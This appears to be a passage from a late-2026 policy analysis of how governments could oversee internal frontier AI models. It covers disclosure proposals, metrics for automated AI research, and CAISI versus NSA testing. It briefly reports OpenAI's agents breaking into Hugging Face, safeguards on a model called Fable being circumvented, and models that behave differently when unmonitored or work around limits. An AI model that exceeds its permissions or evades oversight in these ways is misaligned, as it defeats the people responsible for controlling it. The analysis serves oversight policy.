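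If the Act does apply, it has some advantages over the state laws. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show compliance, lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. But the code requires a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market. Kwon and Casper found that regulators mainly get the company's general safety framework for internal systems.

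The Act's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life cycle. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this duty has significant limits, and that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose. It notes that Article 78(5) lets EU regulators share the resulting information with their US counterparts. US federal officials might therefore learn about an incident at a California company from EU regulators.

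### Three gaps in the comparison

Kwon and Casper compared these three sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025. They found three gaps in all four. The scope is ambiguous, as the European exemptions and the word "extensively" show. The rules are written as if models change in discrete steps, and regulators depend on companies to tell them which internal systems exist.

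Internal systems can change every week because no customer needs a stable version. A company might file its summary on 31 March, train the model further on its own code in April, and let it launch training runs in May. Neither California nor New York defines which of these changes would require an updated summary before the end of June. In the EU, a material change in capabilities leads to a reassessment, but the company decides what is material.

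The lack of independent information is harder to fix by redrafting. Under the Senate bill, regulators could demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and the penalties would apply only to models released externally. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because regulators need information to exercise oversight, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their plans to the regulator before testing begins. Little had changed by October, when *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called an outside report on companies' work towards self-improving AI a "rare look".

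### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the non-profit that favours enforceable federal rules, has proposed a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026). The group had described a detailed mechanism in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which does not include the text of a bill.

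The August blueprint covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its spending test suits internal models better than California's revenue test because it would cover a wealthy laboratory with no products. The group concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, since more efficient methods may produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. It wants the regulator to adjust the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

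The group adapted the timetable from US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and disclose major events within days. Each developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. Congress would set four broad categories of disclosure, and the regulator would define the details.

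The group wants companies to report figures that an auditor can check, mainly the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category. Companies would supplement these figures with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the agents' work was worth. They would also report what share of the agents' output people examined, whether those people had enough time and information to judge the work, and whether they could step in before it fed into further research.

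According to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent produced one substantial result a day and a careful reviewer could check twenty, checking every result would take 1,500 full-time reviewers, and checking a tenth would take 150. A company could report a much higher review rate if its reviewers spent thirty seconds on each result, so the group pairs the rate with a test of whether the oversight is meaningful.

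The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would publish summaries of only the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish an annual report with combined figures. The filings could go to the Commerce Department or to several agencies. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, though the blueprint does not set amounts. The company would not face penalties for correcting an honest mistake or for a truthful disclosure alone.

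That last protection matters because a company's own report could otherwise be used against it, as companies had reason to fear after the June export controls. The protection is incomplete, because the findings could still lead to stricter reporting duties or count against a company that had failed to follow its own safety framework.

A weakness of the four-day rule is that the four days start when the company discovers the change, and a company that measures its automation once a quarter could take up to three months to discover one. The regulator could fix this by requiring monthly measurements, since the companies already collect much of the data for their own use. It would also have to define a "material" change, preferably as a number.

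The group gives three reasons for treating research automation differently from other risks. First, it can speed up progress on all kinds of dangerous capabilities, perhaps faster than regulators can update their standards. Second, people oversee less of the research as automation grows, so reporting is easier to set up early. Third, the evidence on whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or a loop that stalls is in company records that the government cannot see. The third reason is the most persuasive because it should appeal even to people who expect the loop to stall.

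In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits of models before both internal and external deployment.

### The Senate measure and other bills

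On 24 September 2026, Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford presented an AI transparency bill in the Senate. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition regulator, would enforce disclosure requirements for "certain AI companies".

An earlier letter from the same four senators suggests what they have in mind. According to the Office of Senator Britt, they called model and system cards, which companies publish about their models' abilities and risks, "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". A law based on that comparison would produce public documents about products that people can use. It would raise fewer confidentiality questions than the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, but it would reveal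 little about a model that never goes on sale.

The choice of the FTC as enforcer also suggests a focus on consumer protection. The FTC can investigate companies that mislead the public, but it does not specialise in securing model weights or countering foreign spies. Congress usually lets it treat a breach of this kind of law as a breach of one of its own rules, with civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The total could be large if each day or each missing document counted as a separate violation.

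Several House bills would require other kinds of disclosure. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in March, would direct the FTC to set rules on what companies tell the public about training data and algorithms. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from June, would require certain developers to report incidents to the commerce secretary. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier models. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

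None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress and settle whether federal rules should replace the state laws.

California's new legislative session had not begun by 5 December 2026, so nobody had introduced a bill on recursive self-improvement in it. The session opens on 7 December because the state constitution has the legislature convene on the first Monday in December of even-numbered years.

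### Measuring the automation of research

OpenAI supports some government visibility into AI development. It wrote in its June proposal for federal rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) responded in a marked-up copy that the proposal's main requirements relied on methods that "do not yet exist", including ways to measure recursive self-improvement. The institute expected these methods to take years to build. The four measures below are the most plausible candidates for measuring recursive self-improvement, but each can mislead.

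In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its research and development work and collaborated with staff on more than 90% of tasks, according to AFP's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026). A law that required companies to report only "the share of work done by AI" would let Anthropic give any figure from 26% to more than 90%.

A company that wanted to report a low share of work done by agents could have a researcher approve every plan and classify the work as human-led. If it wanted to impress investors, it could raise the share by giving its agents extra trivial tasks. Suppose people and agents each complete 100 equally useful tasks a month. If the agents then take on 200 more that nobody needs, their share rises from 50% to 75% with no gain in research.

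The amount of computing power a company gives to internal use is harder to fake than a survey of staff, because chips and electricity are invoiced. But it does not determine how much work the agents do. If a new model needs half as much computing power for the same task, the company can double its agents' work without changing the figure. Developers also often train a model by having it attempt a task thousands of times, and a company could classify those attempts as either training or use. It could also have its agents use the same service as its customers and count their activity as ordinary traffic.

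A figure for a single model is the least reliable, because researchers can switch to other experiments, as they did when OpenAI restricted Astra. A regulator would need the total across all models, both as an absolute number and as a percentage.

**The gap between internal and released models** depends on the company's release schedule as well as its rate of progress. Suppose again that a company's internal model is two months ahead of its public one and can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. That ratio would rise to about 2.2 if progress became twice as fast, or if progress stayed the same and the company held each model back for four months instead of two. Regulators can tell these cases apart only if they know when the company finished each model.

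A cancelled launch, like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, widens the gap even if the pace of research doesn't change. A company could make the gap look smaller by testing its internal model with fewer tools or less time, or by using a test so easy that both models score nearly 100%. Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying the tests and the computing budget for each attempt.

**Speed-up against a human baseline** is, in principle, the measure closest to what officials want to know, which is how much faster research goes with AI than without it. But nobody can observe the same company without AI, and tests on single tasks exaggerate the overall effect. By Amdahl's law, making a tenth of the work fifty times faster speeds up the whole by only about 11%. The result also depends on the starting point, which for Anthropic's 52-fold figure was inefficient code.

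The human baseline can shift too. Researchers who have worked with AI for two years may be slower without it than they used to be, which would make the AI look better. A company that wanted to appear less automated could compare its models with its best engineers on tasks that suit people. METR had access to Anthropic's internal records and could still give only a wide range for how much progress there had sped up, so a figure from a quarterly form is unlikely to be more precise.

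The measures are more useful together. A company that reported little work done by AI, large amounts of internal computing power and a small research staff would need to explain the mismatch. If the share of work done by AI and the computing power both rose while the pace of progress stayed flat, that would suggest that human review or some other bottleneck was stalling the self-improvement loop. If each new model sped up research by more than the last, gains would be compounding. Regulators would need a series of filings that used the same definitions to detect this.

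Quarterly filings might come too slowly to show recursive self-improvement. If successive models take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to develop, the regulator gets four filings during the first model's development, two during the second's and one during the third's. After that, the company can finish two models between filings. If recursive self-improvement sped up development this much, the regulator would have to rely on the four-day reports.

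### Reports compared with direct testing

A test gives the government its own evidence of what a model can do, but only for the version tested and under the conditions of the test. It can't show how many copies the company runs, what permissions they have or whether anyone reviews their work. Reports can cover all of this, every quarter and for every model, at much lower cost to the government, but the company writes them.

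Companies can also miss warning signs. OpenAI found the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in only afterwards, so an honest report at the end of June might well have left them out. A test of a single agent could also have missed them, because the behaviour developed among many agents. This is a good argument for the record-keeping duty that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, since investigators can go back to logs that nobody thought important at the time.

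Testers can use a company's reports to decide what to examine, and can check whether those reports are accurate. If a filing showed a jump in autonomous work, for example, they could ask for the model that caused it. The blueprint provides for such follow-up examinations by the regulator or an accredited private firm.

Testing needs staff, however, and *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, published in August by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, along with a federal transparency law. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists what companies should disclose, including the tasks that AI can automate, their own progress towards automation and any incidents. It draws partly on work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, including *When AI Builds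 AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report of a workshop on the subject. These recommendations would make much of the information public, whereas the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep most of it confidential. Publication lets independent researchers find errors, but it also encourages companies to choose flattering figures and leave out anything useful to a rival.

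### A civilian recipient or an intelligence agency

Interpreting measures of research automation requires little secret knowledge. An economist or an auditor can judge whether a figure for computing power makes sense, and a civilian agency can publish the combined results and answer questions about them in public. The NSA is better suited to handle details of how a company protects its weights, or signs that a foreign state has broken into the company's systems. It would also benefit from learning which company had the strongest unreleased model, since it wants to use such models itself.

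Civilian agencies have conflicts of their own. A company might be less frank with the FTC because the agency could use a filing in an enforcement case. CAISI has no enforcement powers and knows the technology better, but under OpenAI's plan it would develop its methods with the companies it measures. CAISI's parent department also imposed the June export controls.

Probably the best arrangement is for a civilian agency to receive the main filing and intelligence agencies a separate annex on theft and security. This would work only if the civilian agency could store the main filing securely, because its detailed figures on how a company divides its computing power would also interest a foreign government.

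Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and the Trump administration's lead official on AI, heads a task force that is preparing recommendations on responsible AI development. It first met on 16 October and has 120 days to finish its work. *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the committee on reporting and response, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson leads the one on enforcement and accountability. Soon after the first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that the recommendations would come out in stages, but would not commit to a date.

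## The case for testing by more agencies than the NSA

When President Trump gave the NSA's director the power to designate covered frontier models in June 2026, CAISI, a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, was already testing models before their release. It had voluntary agreements with five developers and had completed more than forty evaluations. Over the following months, the White House restricted what CAISI could publish and brought its leaders under closer control, while companies, legislators and outside groups proposed giving it more money and responsibilities. Their proposals reflect a broader argument that one agency, however skilled, should not be the government's only judge of a model that few others can examine.

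### What five developers agreed to

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the older partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding.

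CAISI's agreements let the government evaluate models before public release, test them again afterward and do research with the companies. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI can test them in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some of the models CAISI had tested by May were state-of-the-art and still unreleased. This access is close to what the NSA gets under Trump's order, and the announcement doesn't mention a cyber threshold or a 30-day limit.

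The announcement also sets no deadline for companies to provide a model, and it mentions no duty to disclose one that a company intends to keep for its own researchers. Like the NSA, CAISI depends on companies to tell it about their unreleased models.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which has members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Evaluators from these agencies can join CAISI's tests, so a company can give access once and have specialists in several fields examine the model. Testing by several agencies therefore existed before the June order, and CAISI, a civilian unit, led it with the NSA taking part.

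### How the White House restricted the unit

The May announcement disappeared from CAISI's website within days. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, by CNN's Gold, cites sources who said the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with the order Trump was about to sign. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was still expected to evaluate models and share its findings within the government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

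These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not confirm the instruction, but they are well supported. CNN's own sources said in August that officials had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and had kept it out of interagency meetings. The Associated Press reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

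The claim that CAISI "stopped publishing" is too broad. NIST (2026) released the unit's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, and six days later CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST's list of CAISI publications also includes an item on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, released in August, and guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. The pause seems to have mainly affected work on American models, including those the public cannot test for itself. Even before June, most of the listed assessments from Trump's second term were of Chinese models.

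Members of both parties objected to the restrictions on CAISI's publishing. In late June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic House member, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The restrictions may therefore have affected even the work that the administration had most reason to publicise.

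CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

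In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. By November the administration had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

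The move could help CAISI. Fall had briefings on Claude Mythos and Fable, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but according to Transformer their work had little influence on the decision to impose export controls. Testers who work near the people making such decisions may get their attention more easily, but may also find it harder to report something unwelcome. Former officials told the Associated Press that the new reporting line is informal, which gives the testers less protection than a written one would.

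### Proposals to strengthen CAISI

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law is the most detailed plan for CAISI. Congress would make CAISI permanent, give it classified computing facilities and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to disclose the findings and how it had responded.

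That evaluation would not cover models that stay inside the company. For those, the blueprint relies on periodic assessments by outside organisations that CAISI has certified. The assessors would look at highly capable internal deployments, the models' security, how the company monitors its own use of them, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. CAISI would develop the measures and pass what it learned to policymakers. These assessments would be broader than the NSA's review because they would cover how a company uses its models as well as what the models can do.

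If CAISI missed the deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release its model without penalty. Suppose CAISI has a month for each evaluation and can finish two a month. If four companies submitted models at once, two could release theirs before their evaluations were finished. Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests a limited extension instead. She also questions whether the government needs a new industry of certified assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner, and would not depend on fees from the companies.

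Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The earlier bill would give CAISI a different job, licensing private organisations to audit AI models. It would also authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

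A more modest House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing work into law, commission a study of where in government CAISI should sit, and authorise $20 million for the unit. A procedural rule prevented members of the House Science Committee from adding more. Some members have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth.

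All these sums are large compared with CAISI's current budget of about $15 million a year. Congress provides $10 million of that, and the rest comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years. CAISI has roughly 30 staff. The UK institute has more than three times as many people and almost six times as much money. Kratsios has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026).

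Money would not make CAISI independent. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making AI policy. Published criteria would help such experts resist pressure. If CAISI announced in advance which results would count as dangerous, outsiders could check whether it had applied the same standard to every company, even if the test questions and results stayed secret.

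According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration refused to release key documents about its framework despite an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

The companies disagree about whether CAISI should have the leading role. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google proposes a new body funded by industry and supervised by the government, while Anthropic wants a new agency with stronger powers. Meta rejects review before release and proposes that companies give the government models that are still being trained, along with staff to help with them. This would involve officials earlier than most other plans would, but Meta's proposal does not mention external audits.

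### Skills that code-breaking does not provide

The simplest argument for using several agencies is that the NSA's expertise covers only part of the danger. Its staff know about codes, networks and computer security. A tester judging whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen has to know which laboratory steps usually fail and whether the model's advice would fix them. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons requires access to secrets that the Energy Department controls. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. Whichever agency holds that information should run the test.

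The NSA could borrow specialists, and the TRAINS Taskforce shows that agencies can lend them. But under the June order the NSA designates models by their hacking ability alone, so a borrowed biologist would have no threshold to apply. Adding agencies would achieve little unless the administration also widened the tests. If it widened the tests but left the NSA in sole charge, the NSA would set standards in subjects where it has no special knowledge.

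The order already formally involves more than one agency, since the Treasury and CISA help design the benchmarks. But CISA is poorly equipped for this work. The administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Treasury knows how an attack might affect banks but is not an obvious choice for testing AI. The NSA is therefore likely to do much of the technical work.

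Testing for loss of control is harder to assign, because no federal agency has long experience of it. Testers have to find out whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, or works around limits during a long task. CAISI had some of the strongest people for this, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on keeping models to their developers' intentions, but by late August CNN was describing him as the unit's former senior technical adviser. He estimated a 20% to 30% chance that current methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A civilian unit could plausibly build this expertise, but only if it keeps the people it hires.

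### Testing a model and wanting to use it

The NSA wants to use the models it tests, which could affect its judgement of them. If a model was excellent at attacking a certain kind of system, the NSA might prefer that the developer not train the ability away. It might also favour a later release, so that it could use the model for longer before foreign states had anything similar. It could act on these preferences without being dishonest, because the order lets officials decide how much of an assessment to share with the developer, and they could sincerely put intelligence needs first.

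Defenders of the NSA can reply that its experience in carrying out attacks also makes it better at testing, and that it has a cybersecurity directorate whose job is defence. Civilian agencies have conflicts of interest too. The Commerce Department wants American companies to sell their products, so it might be too willing to clear a model.

This reply is a strong argument against moving all testing to Commerce, but a weak one against having both agencies test. The NSA might want to keep a capability for itself, while Commerce might want to get a model to market. An assessment that both had to sign would be harder to skew toward either interest. Commerce's CAISI would then need its own access to the model, because a reviewer who sees only the NSA's summary can't tell what the NSA left out.

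### What a second tester would catch

CAISI and the UK institute had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

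If a model's true success rate is 10%, a tester who makes ten attempts will see ten failures about 35% of the time (0.9^10) and may conclude that the model cannot do the task. If a second tester makes ten more attempts, the chance that both see only failures drops to about 12% (0.9^20). But a single tester could get the same result with twenty attempts, so this is a reason to do more testing but not to add another agency.

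A second agency is more useful when it tests differently from the first. It may give the model better tools, word its requests differently or think of a danger the first agency overlooked. Transformer reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, since companies choose which findings to include, but it does suggest that the British testers gave the companies something they had not obtained elsewhere.

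Testing by more than one agency can still miss weaknesses. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards, which both governments had tested. Adding agencies also increases false alarms. If two agencies each wrongly label a safe model dangerous 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 10% of safe models will get at least one false alarm. When the agencies disagree, they should repeat the disputed test before anyone restricts the model.

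### Results that others can read

A civilian agency can publish its findings more easily than the NSA can, so outside researchers can correct them. CAISI's report on Kimi K3 describes the tests, the number of attempts and the limits of the exercise, which lets readers judge how much the results mean. For example, the simulated network had no active defenders, and one of the overall scores came from a single benchmark. Readers can also see that CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the comparison does not reflect what ordinary customers can get those models to do.

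The report also shows that civilian testers can work with allies. Britain depends on many of the same models and software as the United States but has no say in the American review. Joint tests give British officials evidence they helped produce and let the United States use a larger testing staff.

The NSA shares information with allies too, through long-standing intelligence arrangements, and can send them details that CAISI could not publish. But that information usually goes to people with security clearances. Much of the software that needs repair belongs to hospitals, banks and small companies, so an ally's intelligence service may know about a danger long before the people who could fix it.

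Publishing test results is less useful for an internal model. Kimi K3 was already on the market when CAISI assessed it, and its owner was about to release the weights. A public report on an unreleased American model could reveal its existence, help rivals judge how far ahead the company is, or point attackers to a new technique. The advantage of civilian testing would then depend on partial publication. For example, the government could disclose that it tested a model, which dangers it tested for, and whether it found a serious problem. Even these limited disclosures would let the public see whether testing was taking place.

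### The costs of adding agencies

CAISI's small size is the best argument for relying on the NSA. The NSA has a far larger workforce, though its exact size is secret, and it already has cleared staff, classified networks and knowledge of foreign attacks. CAISI completed a little over 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first agreements, or about 23 a year. If each of the five developers trained a new best model every two months, CAISI would need to complete 30 a year just to test each model once. Testing important checkpoints as well would far exceed its past rate.

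Some officials told CNN that CAISI is the only agency properly staffed to test unreleased models and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. Which agency is better suited may depend on the task. The NSA has more people who can judge an attack on a military network, but it may have few who know how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. Secrecy rules also make it harder to explain a flaw to the engineers who have to fix it, because many of them lack clearances.

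More testers create more opportunities for leaks. Even if they all worked on the company's servers and had no copies of the model weights, each agency would keep its own test results, which can also be valuable if leaked. A joint team with one set of records would be safer than five separate reviews.

Joint testing would also be easier on the companies. If five agencies each took two weeks in turn, testing would last ten weeks, more than twice the maximum under Trump's order. Each agency would need engineers to explain the model, and only a few people in a company may understand a new model well enough to do so. This would burden a small developer more than Google.

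The hardest problem is deciding who is responsible. On 3 August 2026, Democrats in the US Senate sent questions about the review of frontier models to six officials, none of whom runs the NSA: the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. The senators asked for the government's "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already clashed by June.

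If several agencies tested models, each could assume that another had checked for a danger, and a company could quote whichever result suited it or receive contradictory instructions. The last of these nearly happened with Fable, when Commerce restricted the model over a weakness in its safeguards even though, by Anthropic's account, the department's own testers rated those safeguards highly.

These are good reasons to put one official in charge of the decision, but not to rely on a single source of evidence. Several agencies could test a model together, record where they disagree and send their findings to a named official. If the official rejected a warning, he or she would have to explain why, at least to Congress.

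### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has more reason than most developers to worry about how officials might use test results. In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, effectively blacklisted the company by declaring it a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Within about two months the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies work around the designation and use Anthropic's newest models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump later told Axios that he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security.

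The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

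That argument makes cooperation with testers awkward. Testers want a company to show that it can change a model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse a dangerous request, but the same evidence shows that the company can influence the model. A developer that quickly fixed a flaw for CAISI might therefore give the Pentagon's lawyers evidence to cite.

When Anthropic volunteers a model for the NSA's review, it gives its secrets to an agency that wants to use the model and is part of the Defense Department, which Anthropic is fighting in court. CAISI is less involved in the dispute, which is a practical argument for civilian testing. But CAISI is not neutral toward Anthropic either, since its parent department imposed the June export controls and the White House removed a CAISI director who had worked for the company.

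Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence that the risk is tolerable. The company kept working closely with the White House during the case, and the NSA tried Mythos while the Pentagon's designation was in force. But Anthropic may have cooperated because refusing looked more dangerous.

The danger is greater for an internal model. Government lawyers can buy access to a public model and find its faults themselves, but almost everything they know about an internal one comes from the company. The government also has a problem, because a company in a lawsuit has another reason to show testers a well-behaved version of its model, and the testers may struggle to tell whether the company's staff use the same version.

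A memorandum of understanding offers limited protection because it often creates no rights that a court will enforce. Congress could do better by barring officials from using voluntary test results in contract disputes or as grounds for a supply-chain designation, with an exception for an immediate danger. The exception would have to be narrow, because if the Pentagon alone could decide what counted as an immediate danger, Anthropic would be no safer than it is now. Without such protection, a company can probably open its models to the government only if it trusts the officials involved, who change jobs often.

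### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, on 4 October and named it the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, and says Ferguson helps lead the group. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

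Trump asked the task force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It has 120 days, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to complete a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Neither account describes any power for the task force to test a model or to make a company provide one.

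There are some signs that it could widen testing. The FTC's involvement adds a civilian regulator with experience investigating companies, and Kupor's office could make it easier to hire AI specialists for CAISI. Clayton is a former financial regulator, not a career intelligence officer. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how a government gets companies to disclose things they would rather keep private.

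The force's membership is further evidence that it will draw AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. Its members include Clayton, who oversees those agencies, including the NSA, and the defence secretary, whose department contains the NSA. Michael, another member, also works in that department. Neither published list of members includes the commerce secretary or anyone from CAISI. Eight days after the announcement, news came that CAISI's three senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, who are not on the lists either.

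Although Pentagon and intelligence officials hold many of the task force's senior seats, it could still recommend civilian testing, and a director of national intelligence might be well placed to make the NSA share what it learns. It matters a great deal whether the task force recommends giving CAISI its own access to unreleased models or only a summary of what the NSA has found. Meanwhile, CAISI is continuing its technical work on its own timetable. It has published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI, and will accept comments until 22 February 2027, three weeks after the task force's report is due.

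## Proposals to let government delay or block the use of new models

The NSA and CAISI can test an unreleased model if its developer agrees, but neither can order the company to stop using it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a law giving the US government that power. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Members of Congress had already proposed ways to block or ban dangerous models. None of these proposals is in force. Amodei had first called for a slowdown eleven weeks before 30 November, and *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that no new laws had followed.

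### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's demands have grown over the year. In June he wanted the tests in Trump's order to become mandatory and to cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated R&D as well as hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he wanted companies to slow down, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors across the industry and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

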